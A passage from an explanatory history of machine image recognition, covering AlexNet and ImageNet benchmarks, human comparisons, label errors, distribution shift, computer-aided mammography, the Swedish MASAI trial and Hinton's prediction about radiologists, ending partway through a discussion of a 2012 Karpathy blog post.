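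A network of that size could easily memorise its examples, since it had almost 50 weights for every training photograph. The team limited this with dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers for each training photograph, so that no unit can rely on a particular other unit being there. Training also required so much arithmetic that the team ran it on two graphics processors, chips used in video games to perform thousands of identical multiplications at once. Most of a convolutional network's arithmetic is of this kind. Training took five to six days.

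The other entrants in 2012 had the same photographs as AlexNet's team, but the best of them, using established methods, had an error of 26.2%. This was slightly worse than the previous year's winner, though the task was probably a little harder because the organisers had replaced 90 categories with dog breeds. Data alone was therefore not enough, and neither was the method, since LeCun's group had already trained convolutional networks by back-propagation in 1989, on a few thousand digits. AlexNet's team combined this old method with far more examples and enough computing power to learn from them.

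Reports of AlexNet's victory sometimes overstate it. Li and Krishna write that its accuracy was 41% higher than the runner-up's, but this seems to be the reduction in error rate. A version trained on extra data had an error rate of 15.3%, about 42% lower than the runner-up's 26.2%. The corresponding accuracies are 84.7% and 73.8%.

AlexNet was still a narrow system that chose from a fixed list and needed hundreds of labelled examples of each category. The method was easier to adapt to new tasks than the finished program was. The Toronto team also won the contest's localisation task by training a network to predict rectangles, and most entrants switched to convolutional networks within a year. Engineers then found that many of the features a network learned from ImageNet were useful for other tasks, so they could retrain it with fewer examples, which made each new narrow system easier to build.

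### A bird in a national park

On 24 September 2014 Randall Munroe published an *xkcd* comic in which a boss asks a programmer for an app that checks whether a user took a photo in a national park and whether the photo shows a bird. She says the first check will take a few hours, but the second will need a research team and five years. Munroe wrote in the caption that it can be hard to explain the difference between the easy and the "virtually impossible". He also repeated the old story that Marvin Minsky once expected students to solve the problem in a summer.

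On 20 October the photo-sharing site Flickr published a web page called Park or Bird. It used the location stored with a photograph to check whether the photograph was taken in a park, and a convolutional network to check whether it showed a bird.

Engineers could build the page within four weeks of the comic because the networks it used already worked. The research behind those networks had taken many teams much longer than five years. Even so, Munroe, who was well informed about computing, was about two years behind. Google's 6.7% result had come out at the start of September, and the contest's list included dozens of bird species. A program that can usually tell those species apart can also tell that a photograph shows a bird. Munroe's point about explaining difficulty still holds, because for decades recognizing a bird had been much harder than checking whether a photograph was taken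 in a park.

### How one student became the human benchmark

The 2014 results made Andrej Karpathy, then a graduate student in the Stanford group that organised the contest, wonder how well a person would do. Karpathy (2014) explains in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet* that people don't automatically score 100%, because the workers who labelled the photographs had answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture showed a Border Terrier, whereas a contestant has to choose between the Border Terrier and 999 other categories, including more than a hundred other dog breeds.

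Karpathy worked with a list of the categories and 13 example photographs of each. He practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 from the test set at about one a minute, or about 25 hours in total. His top-5 error was 5.1%, while GoogLeNet, Google's winning network, had 6.8% on the same photographs. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 photographs and labelled 258, had an error of 12.0%, so the 5.1% describes one person rather than people in general.

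People with less practice did worse. The research group AI Impacts had five people try the task, and their accuracies ranged from 74% to 89%, with a median of 81% (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*, 2020). The date on which machines overtook humans therefore depends on which people they are compared with. The winning network was ahead of the median of these five in 2012, slightly ahead of the second annotator in 2013, and ahead of Karpathy in 2015.

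Karpathy and GoogLeNet also made different mistakes.

| Cause of error | GoogLeNet (about 100 errors) | Karpathy (about 76 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Several listed objects in one picture | 24 | 12 |
| Object small or thin | 22 | 0 |
| Photographer had applied a filter | 13 | 0 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or shadow | 6 | 0 |
| Similar breeds or species | 7 | 28 |
| Did not think of the right category | n/a | 18 |
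| Too few examples of the category | n/a | 4 |

Most of Karpathy's errors came from not knowing the list of categories or the animals. GoogLeNet often failed on things that a child would recognise. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand, which a person recognises as a quill from their position.

In February 2015 Microsoft researchers reported a top-5 error of 4.94% and said they had surpassed human performance. The difference between that and Karpathy's 5.1% is about two mistakes on 1,500 photographs. His rate could easily have been anywhere from 4% to 6% on a different sample. Microsoft's 3.6% later that year was clearly better than Karpathy's rate.

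Shankar and colleagues compared people and models more carefully. Five of the researchers spent weeks learning the categories, wrote a 400-page guide to telling them apart, and had help from a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. Each then labelled 2,000 photographs, half of them from ImageNet. The researchers allowed one guess per photograph and accepted any valid label, because about a fifth of ImageNet photographs have more than one. The best person was right on 97.3% of the ImageNet photographs and the best model of 2020 on 95.5%. The five people were 3 to 9 percentage points ahead of the models of early 2015. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person scored 99% and the best model 95%. The ten photographs that all five people got wrong showed nine dogs and a monkey.

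This overturns the 2015 claim as most people would understand it, though the five people had prepared far more than most would. Yet Karlsson notes in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition* that the 2024 edition of Stanford's *AI Index* still gave 2015 as the year machines surpassed humans. He also describes fooling a Google vision service with three photographs that his three-year-old recognised. Three photographs chosen to fool a program show little about how often it fails, so his case rests mostly on Shankar's evidence.

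### New photographs from the old recipe

By 2018 researchers had been comparing their programs on the same ImageNet photographs for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested whether the programs would do as well on new photographs. They repeated the original procedure as closely as they could, using photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and Mechanical Turk workers who followed the same instructions. This gave them a test set of 10,000 photographs, now usually called ImageNetV2.

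"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" (2019) tested existing programs on new photographs, collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. Every program did worse on the new photographs than on the original test set, most of them by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best program's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% when it had a single guess. When it had five guesses, its accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress.

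Chance cannot explain this, because the margin of error on 10,000 photographs is about one point. A more worrying explanation is that researchers had tuned their programs to the old test photographs. If so, the newest programs, which had gone through the most tuning, should have lost the most. In fact AlexNet lost 12.5 points and the best program lost 10.7, and the ranking of the programs hardly changed. Recht and colleagues fitted a line to the scores:

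new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A program that gained ten points on the old photographs typically gained about 11 on the new ones. A program that picks the right label out of 1,000 for 72% of unseen photographs has learned to do much more than recognise ImageNet's own pictures, so Karlsson was wrong to conclude from the drop in accuracy that the programs were good only at that.

Recht and colleagues thought that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they kept only the candidates that workers had accepted most readily, the programs almost regained their old scores. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why the two sets might differ. Recht's team had tried to match them on the share of workers who accepted each photograph, but they estimated that share from only a handful of workers, which made it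 noisy. If 70% of all workers would accept a photograph, at least nine in a sample of ten will do so about 15% of the time, and the photograph will seem easier than it is. If the new pool had more of these borderline photographs, the matched set would still be harder. After Engstrom and colleagues corrected for this, 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

The people in Shankar's study supply the missing comparison, because the other half of their photographs came from the new set.

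| Correct on | ImageNet | New photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a common 2015 design | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| Best model of 2020 | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Lowest-scoring person | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Highest-scoring person | 97.3% | 96.5% |

All five people scored within a point of their earlier result, while the models lost 5 to 8 points even when any valid label counted as correct. The new photographs may have been slightly harder, but not by enough to make much difference to the people's scores. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data engineers used to build a system and the data it meets in use, and the shift here was about as mild as possible.

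### Odd angles, backgrounds and surfaces

Photographs on Flickr tend to show a chair upright, in a room and from the front. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues removed these regularities by having people photograph household objects at random angles, from random viewpoints and against random backgrounds, so a chair might lie on its side on a bed. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), the collection has 50,000 photographs in 313 categories, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. Programs trained on ImageNet did 40% to 45% worse on ObjectNet.

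Part of that drop is due to clutter. Ali Borji objected in a reanalysis, *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), that the programs had to name one object but were given whole scenes with several. When he tested them on the object alone, cropped from the scene, they recovered a substantial part of the loss. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) takes this as a sign that the programs depended on backgrounds. Other researchers had already found that networks could often name the category in popular collections even with the object removed from the picture.

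Surface texture can also mislead a network. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the outline of one thing and the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50 chose it about 22% of the time and the texture otherwise. There were earlier signs of this in the ImageNet contest, where Russakovsky and colleagues found that the best entries were right on 90.5% of objects with no texture and 94.6% of objects with a little.

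Changes too small for people to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph. Smithsonian magazine's *Computers Are Getting Much Better at Image Recognition* describes how MIT students altered the pixels of a cat photograph in 2017 so that a Google network labelled it guacamole. Someone has to calculate such a change deliberately, so it matters more for security than for sorting personal photos. But it shows that the network was using something other than what makes a cat look like a cat to people.

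### Wrong labels

The contest's organisers checked 1,500 of their own labels in 2014 and found five errors, or 0.3%. Later estimates are much higher. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) cites one of 5.83%. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), seven trained annotators checked all 50,000 photographs that researchers normally use for testing and judged about 12% of the labels wrong. A third of the photographs had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing on the list of categories. One "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder, a very similar American snake, which the annotators confirmed by tracing the picture to a biologist in Utah. Some of the rise comes from the annotators redefining categories whose names did not fit the pictures.

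Bad labels can make a model look less accurate than it is. Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of five review all 676 apparent mistakes of a large 2022 model. In 298 cases the model was right or the answer was unclear, often because the label was bad. The review raised the model's measured accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. That is higher than the best person's score in Shankar's study, but nobody reviewed that person's mistakes as carefully. About 40% of the model's remaining mistakes would look obviously wrong to people, such as calling pieces of dough a jigsaw puzzle.

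Wrong labels can also raise a program's score, because the program gets credit for repeating them. Volkov's annotators found 4,150 photographs with a wrong label where another label on the list was right. The strongest classifier they tested, EVA-02, agreed with the old labels on 91.33% of the 48,114 photographs that show something on the list, or about 43,940. On the photographs whose old labels were correct, it gave a valid answer about 42,570 times. So it must have agreed with a wrong label at least 1,370 times, on about a third of the mislabelled photographs. It gave the right answer on another third.

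EVA-02 matched so many wrong labels because its training photographs were found through the same kinds of search and labelled by the same kind of yes-or-no vote, so their labels had similar mistakes. Some of the mislabelled pictures are also lookalikes that would fool most people. Hénaff, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2020) had similarly found that recent classifiers improved much less on the corrected labels they had collected than on the original ones. Some of the progress on ImageNet in those years was in predicting how ImageNet's workers would label a picture.

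### Why fitting a curve leaves gaps like these

Suppose a program has to sort photographs into boats and cars. In the training photographs, 95% of the boats are near water, but only 5% of the cars are. The program can also measure the object's shape, which gives the right answer 90% of the time. Training minimizes errors, so the program learns to follow the water whenever water and shape disagree. On a benchmark drawn from the same source, it scores 95%. If the boats and cars are instead photographed in random places, the water no longer helps and the program's score falls to 50%, although a program that used only the shape would still score 90%.

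A program that ignores boats can score higher on the benchmark than one that recognizes them, so we can't tell from the score which kind we have. Training rewards anything that predicts the label in the photographs at hand, including the texture of a cat's fur or the habits of a group of labellers. We would therefore expect a system that fits a function to a particular collection, as Darwiche described, to score high on familiar photographs and much lower on unfamiliar ones.

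The programs' drop in accuracy on new photographs is also evidence about general intelligence. Someone who knows what boats are for will recognise one on a trailer, and the accuracy of the people in Shankar's study barely changed with the new photographs. If naming objects had required a mind like theirs, the programs should have been about as steady. People use context too, which is how they recognise the quill, but they can discount it when it misleads them.

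Defenders of the networks reply that the gaps have shrunk as the networks have grown and the training photographs have become more varied. In the fitted line from Recht and colleagues, more accurate networks already had smaller drops. In Shankar's table, the best model, trained on a billion Instagram pictures, lost 5.9 points, while ResNet-50 lost 8.4. A bigger change came in 2021 with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. It scored 76.2% on ImageNet, the same as an older network trained on ImageNet's labels. On the categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the older network scored 32.6% and CLIP scored 72.3%.

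If a collection includes enough photographs of boats on trailers, water becomes a poor guide to whether a picture shows a boat, and the program has to learn the boat's shape. This suggests that much of the trouble came from the training photographs and that narrow systems can overcome it. But CLIP is less clearly a narrow system than AlexNet was. It was trained on captions that could mention anything, and it could sort pictures into categories that nobody had listed during training. The largest gains in robustness came with a wider range of training material, so they can't show that a system with a fixed list of categories would have made the same gains.

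### ImageNet in 2026

The contest ended in 2017, but researchers still report ImageNet scores in most papers on new vision models. In the scores below, from Volkov and colleagues, each program had one guess per image. The last column gives the score when the program received only a tight crop around one object.

| Model | Original labels | Corrected labels | Tight crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 91.3% | 91.4% | 58.0% |
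| EfficientNet-L2 (trained on ImageNet labels) | 89.8% | 90.5% | 59.1% |
| SigLIP2-g (trained on pictures and captions) | 86.7% | 89.0% | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.4 (general-purpose) | 72.5% | 77.6% | not tested |
| Gemma 4 (general-purpose) | 69.5% | 74.9% | 59.7% |

Classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels still lead, but the general-purpose models gain most from the corrections to those labels. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, had found the same for the older GPT-4o, whose accuracy rose from 76.4% to 82.4% on a subset of 625 categories. They also showed GPT-4o's answers to annotators who had disagreed with it, and in about half of the disputed cases the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own.

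The specialists still depend heavily on an object's surroundings. EVA-02 beats Gemma 4 by 16 points on whole photographs but loses to it by almost two on the crops. Some crops are only a few dozen pixels wide, and nobody could name the objects in those without the rest of the picture. But EVA-02 still scored about 14 points lower than on whole photographs when the researchers widened each crop as far as possible without including another labelled object.

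Drawings, toys and other stylised versions of objects are also still hard to classify, as they were for GoogLeNet in 2014. All ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested did worse on them. The general-purpose models scored 1 to 2 points lower, and one of the classifiers almost 10 points lower.

The successor tests also contain wrong labels, so some of the failures they recorded were errors in the labels. Volkov and colleagues estimated the number of wrong labels from photographs on which two very different models agreed with each other but not with the label. After allowing for cases in which both models would be wrong, they estimated that at least 436 of ImageNetV2's 10,000 photographs were mislabeled, and at least 436 of the 18,574 in ObjectNet's shared categories.

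None of this kept object recognition out of everyday products. Li and Krishna mention image search and phones that sort photographs by face, the uses they had in mind when they started. Mistakes there do little harm, but mistakes with medical images are more serious. ImageNet also has no pictures of tumours, and medical images are harder to label. Its 50,000 crowd workers could decide whether a picture showed a whippet, but only specialists, who are scarce and expensive, can label a mammogram.

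## From a good classifier to a useful one: reading mammograms, 1998 to 2026

A screening mammogram is a breast X-ray of a woman who has no symptoms. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, reads it and first decides whether it is normal or the woman should be called back for more tests. The task seems ideal for an image classifier because there are only two answers, the pictures are all of the same kind, and many screening programmes are short of radiologists. Companies have sold software for it since 1998, but it took more than twenty years for a large randomised trial to show that such software could help radiologists find more cancers.

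### Why most alarms are false

Doctors judge a reader of mammograms, human or machine, by two rates. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer the reader calls back, and specificity is the share of women without cancer the reader does not call back. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, measured both in American clinics. Radiologists working without detection software had a sensitivity of 87.3% and a specificity of 91.4%. About 5 in every 1,000 mammograms were of women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year. On average, those rates give the following results for 1,000 women.

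| | Called back | Not called back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 4.4 | 0.6 | 5 |
| No cancer | 85.6 | 909.4 | 995 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The radiologists are right about more than nine women in ten, but about 95% of the alarms are false because women without breast cancer outnumber those with it by 199 to 1. Viola and Jones's search for faces involved a similar imbalance.

If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *p* the share of women who have cancer, the share of alarms that are real is:

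s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

With *p* at 0.5%, the radiologists are right in 4.9% of their alarms. If half the women had cancer, radiologists with the same two rates would be right in 91%. Researchers often test readers on collections with many extra cancers, because a realistic collection would need thousands of mammograms to include a few dozen cancers. A reader's alarms will be much more reliable on such a collection than in a clinic.

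By the same formula, a reader who halved the false alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real cancers from 4.9% to 9.3%, while one who never missed a cancer would raise it only to 5.5%.

Overall accuracy, the kind of score researchers report for ImageNet, is almost useless for judging mammogram readings. A program that labelled every mammogram "normal" would be right for 99.5% of women, compared with 91.4% for the radiologists in the table, but it would never find a cancer.

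Any reader can raise one of the two rates by calling back more women or fewer, but doing so lowers the other. Researchers therefore compare readers using the area under the curve, or AUC, which doesn't depend on how cautious a reader is. It is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect reader scores 1.

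### Computer-aided detection

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marked suspicious spots on a mammogram, and the radiologist decided whether each mark needed a closer look. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such product in 1998. Most of the early support came from laboratory studies that counted how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms, and it did well by that measure.

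American clinics were slow to adopt CAD until the government paid them to. In 2001 radiologists used it on less than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, began to pay more for mammograms read with CAD, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screenings. *Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service* explains the higher payment as a response to a shortage of radiologists willing to read mammograms at the existing rates. Clinics earned the extra fee whether or not CAD worked, unlike banks, which saved money with cheque readers only if the machines worked.

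In 2007, Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues published the first large study of CAD's effects in ordinary clinics. It covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 clinics in three states. Seven of the clinics started using CAD during the study, so the researchers could compare those clinics' results before and after.

| Seven clinics | Before CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|
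| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women called back, per 1,000 | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies, per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The rise in sensitivity could easily have been chance, because few women in the CAD group had cancer, but the fall in specificity was much too large to be chance. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007), a press release from the US government's medical research agency, gives the researchers' estimate that CAD led to 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for every additional cancer it found. Even that estimate seems to depend on the uncertain gain in sensitivity being real.

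Lehman and colleagues addressed most of the fair objections to that study, which were that it covered one early product, that many of the mammograms were on film, and that the radiologists were still learning to use CAD. They examined 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. The radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with CAD made no difference. Lehman and colleagues estimated that Americans were paying more than $400 million a year for the software.

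The number of marks probably explains much of this. Lehman and colleagues considered the most optimistic view of CAD, in which it finds one cancer per 1,000 women that the radiologist would have missed. It would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's mammograms. A radiologist who correctly dismissed 98.5% of 2,000 false marks would still act on 30 of them, about the same as the increase in callbacks per 1,000 women at Fenton's seven clinics.

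CAD may also have made some radiologists less careful where it left no mark. In a separate analysis by Lehman's team, 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The team advised caution about this comparison, since it covered only some of the radiologists, who may also have used CAD more often on difficult mammograms. An earlier experiment had found that radiologists were less likely to report certain visible abnormalities when CAD had not marked them.

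The only thing radiologists found more often with CAD was ductal carcinoma in situ, at 1.2 cases per 1,000 mammograms compared with 0.9 without it. In this condition, the abnormal cells have not spread beyond a milk duct, and in some women they never will. The software was good at marking the specks of calcium that often accompany the condition.

CAD did better when researchers tested it as a replacement for a second radiologist. Some countries have two radiologists read every mammogram, which finds more small cancers but takes twice as much work. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial with 31,057 women, compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists working without it. According to the radiology news site AuntMinnie, the results were similar. So CAD could be a useful substitute for a second radiologist even if it didn't help a radiologist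 who was already reading alone.

### The Swedish trial

By the late 2010s, companies were replacing CAD with convolutional networks. *ESR Essentials*, recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that one such system beat 61% of 101 radiologists on collections of mammograms from earlier studies. In laboratory studies of this kind, AI systems had a combined AUC of 0.87 and radiologists 0.81. But when researchers compared the systems with radiologists' original decisions about consecutive women in real screening programmes, the systems and radiologists did about equally well. As with the claims of human parity on ImageNet, the result depended on how researchers measured human performance.

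The strongest evidence on how such a system performs in use comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as was standard. In the other group, software first estimated the risk that the mammogram showed cancer. Mammograms with a low or intermediate risk went to one radiologist, and those with a high risk went to two (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*). The software also helped the radiologists look for cancers.

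At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram, and the software mainly decided which ones needed a second reading. About 90% did not, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Double reading for 1,000 women takes 2,000 readings. Reading 900 women's mammograms once and 100 women's twice takes 1,100, or 45% fewer, which is almost exactly the 44% cut in workload that the trial's interim analysis found. The bank's cheque reader had handled the easy cases without clerks, whereas radiologists in Sweden still saw the easy cases but spent less time on them.

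The trial mainly tested whether dropping those second readings would leave more cancers undetected. Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The numbers of cancers found at screening come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of research from 2015 to 2025.

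| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, at roughly 82 women against 93. With so few cases, the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the result does not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The trial was designed to show only that AI support would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.

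The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it is harder to interpret than it looks. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, found at screening or afterwards, that were found at screening. In the AI group, that is 6.4 out of 7.95 per 1,000 women. Because the trial assigned women at random, both groups should have included about the same number of women with cancer, yet the control group's total was only 6.76. Compared with the control group, the software and radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only 0.2 fewer turned up later.

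Apart from chance, the difference has two likely explanations. Some cancers in the AI group may have been diagnosed years before they would have caused symptoms, which would be valuable. Or some of those cancers might never have caused trouble, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% if AI support had found the extra 1.4 cancers without preventing any interval cancers, so we cannot tell from the sensitivity figures which explanation is right.

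Other results favour the first explanation. The improvement with AI was in finding invasive cancers, which have spread into the surrounding tissue, rather than cancers in situ, where the improvement with CAD had been. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), though these comparisons were only descriptive. Learning whether AI support saves lives would require following the women for much longer.

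The 73.8% in Sweden and the 87.3% in the United States do not show that American radiologists are better. Lehman's team counted cancers diagnosed within a year of a mammogram, while the Swedish researchers waited about twice as long and so learned of more missed cancers. Swedish radiologists also called back only about 20 women per 1,000, compared with about 90 in the American study. About a quarter of the women called back in Sweden had cancer.

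The trial tested the software, its detection support and the sorting of mammograms together, so it can't show which of them made the difference. The software was clearly better than the old CAD programs, since false alarms did not increase. But how the trial used it mattered at least as much for the workload. In Korea's national programme, only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to drop. A study there found 13.8% more cancers with AI support, without a significant change in the number of women called back, but it saved no readings.

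Results from routine use also favor AI support. In a German study of more than 460,000 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it. The study did not assign women at random, so part of that difference may come from which mammograms the radiologists chose to read with AI.

### Hinton's advice

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, whose team had built AlexNet, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, according to The New Republic. The following year, researchers released CheXNet, a network trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. It detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, according to *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress.

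In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, the economist Joshua Gans writes that Hinton's forecast, that AI would take over diagnosis from images, was within his expertise. He argues that Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists also depended on many things outside that expertise.

The advice turned out badly. The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune that the number of radiologists practising in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). Their average pay was $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from 2024. In May 2026 one recruiting site counted 7,469 open positions, 1,470 of them open for more than 60 days.

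Pay is the most informative of these figures. If hospitals had lost interest in hiring radiologists, pay would probably have fallen, but the number of radiologists would have kept growing for a while because training takes five or six years after medical school. A doctor who started training in 2016 would have finished around 2022, during a shortage. Hinton's remark may have made the shortage slightly worse, since the New Republic article's writer, a doctor in training, knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

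Radiologists have kept their jobs while using AI. *This job has become the ultimate case study* (2026), a CNN article, reports that 1,041 of the 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices with FDA approval are for radiology. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota uses more than 250 AI models, with the most in radiology and cardiology. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the clinic has increased its number of radiologists by 55% since 2016, to more than 400. The American College of Radiology expects the national supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*).

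Some reports of a shortage are about technologists, who take the images, rather than radiologists. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Patrick O'Donnell and Jones, November 2026) reported that radiologists were still in demand, but the San Francisco area shortage it described was of 600 technologists.

Hinton told Lohr in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only the analysis of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expected radiologists and AI to interpret most images together within a few years.

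### Why radiologists still had work

Most of the software does much less with an image than a radiologist does. Charles Kahn, who edits a journal on AI in radiology, told Lohr that the tools mostly "look for one thing". CheXNet could excel at detecting pneumonia and still be no help with a broken rib in the same X-ray. The forecasters had programs that could tell a dog from a sailboat, but John Mongan, a radiologist at the University of California, San Francisco, says in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that they "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

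Radiologists also advise surgeons, talk to patients and interpret findings in the light of a patient's medical history, and some perform procedures. Herpfer argues that when AI takes over some of a doctor's tasks, the doctor spends more time on the others. This explains why the profession has survived, but not why it has grown. Suppose reading images takes half of a radiologist's week and software halves that time. A department of 100 radiologists could then spend more time with patients, or do the same work with 75 radiologists. The choice depends on whether there is more work worth paying for.

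Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. If software cut the time needed for each scan by a fifth, a 25% rise in the number of scans would take up all the time saved, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Quiroz-Gutierrez attributes part of the growth to doctors ordering more imaging because AI tools have made it faster and cheaper. But the population was also aging and more Americans had health insurance, so it is hard to say how much of the growth would have happened without AI.

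Many tools saved less time than their accuracy suggests. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down, because they have to check which of its findings are real. CAD had the same problem. The clearest savings come from more routine tasks. At the Mayo Clinic, a program that measures kidney volume saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time, and Rad AI says its software saves close to an hour a shift by drafting the conclusions of reports.

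American hospitals also have financial and legal reasons not to let software read scans alone, however accurate it is. Medicare and Medicaid, the government's health insurance programmes, pay for reading a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, so a hospital that relied on software alone would give up much of its income. It would also take on an unknown legal risk, because nobody has settled who is responsible when software misses a tumour.

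### The case that replacement is only late

These obstacles need not last. Governments can change payment rules, and developers can replace software that looks for one thing with software that looks for many. AuntMinnie's *The John Henry Generation* predicts that AI will start as a second reader, then read alone in emergency departments and at night, when radiologists are scarce. It would then move to ordinary daytime work and finally to difficult specialities such as complex MRI scans. On this view, the growth in radiologists' pay and numbers since 2016 shows only that the change is slow.

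Mammography offers the best evidence for this view. The Swedish trial cut the number of readings by nearly half. In a separate study, ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus AI found slightly more cancers than the usual two radiologists. AI as the only first reader found 98% as many as the pair, with a margin of error from 93% to 104%. If Hinton meant only the reading of images, he was close to right about this one examination by the end of his ten years.

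When AI judged a mammogram suspicious in ScreenTrustCAD, however, a meeting of radiologists made the final decision on whether to call the woman back. Po-Hao Chen, a radiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, told CNN that much of an algorithm's performance comes from having an expert review its output.

Radiologists are also a less reliable safeguard when they trust the software too much. Knowable Magazine describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when influenced by an AI's answers. A programme that relies on one radiologist to catch the software's mistakes needs that radiologist to keep carefully checking mammograms the software has called low-risk, even though almost all of them are normal.

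Software could do the first reading of every mammogram, but radiologists would still have to follow up the women called back, about 20 in every 1,000 screened in a programme like Sweden's. Each of them needs an examination, perhaps a biopsy, and someone to tell her the result. If radiologists read fewer normal mammograms, they could do more of this follow-up, or Sweden could train fewer of them.

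## General-purpose models take up vision, 2021 to 2026

Mammogram software, cheque readers and ImageNet classifiers all pick from fixed lists of answers, and none needed general intelligence. Hofstadter and the builders of the knowledge-based vision programs were thinking of the harder task of seeing as flexibly as a person does, even when nobody has prepared labels for the scene. Since 2021, general-purpose models have begun to do some of this.

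### A toe on the scale

In August 2010, Barack Obama jokingly put a toe on the scale while his trip director, Marvin Nicholson, was weighing himself in a university locker room. The photographer Pete Souza took a picture (Eversberg, 2024, *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*).

In October 2012, the autumn in which AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, Andrej Karpathy wrote a gloomy blog post about that picture. Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, listed what a viewer has to work out to find it funny:

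- There are three mirrors, so some of the people are reflections.
- A man is standing on a scale. It covers only a few white pixels, so we infer it partly from his pose.
- Obama's foot is pressing on the scale, which measures force, so the reading will be too high.
- The man doesn't know this, because he can't see behind him.
- People worry about their weight, so the number is about to confuse him.
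- The onlookers can tell that he will be confused and find it funny, all the more because the culprit is the president.

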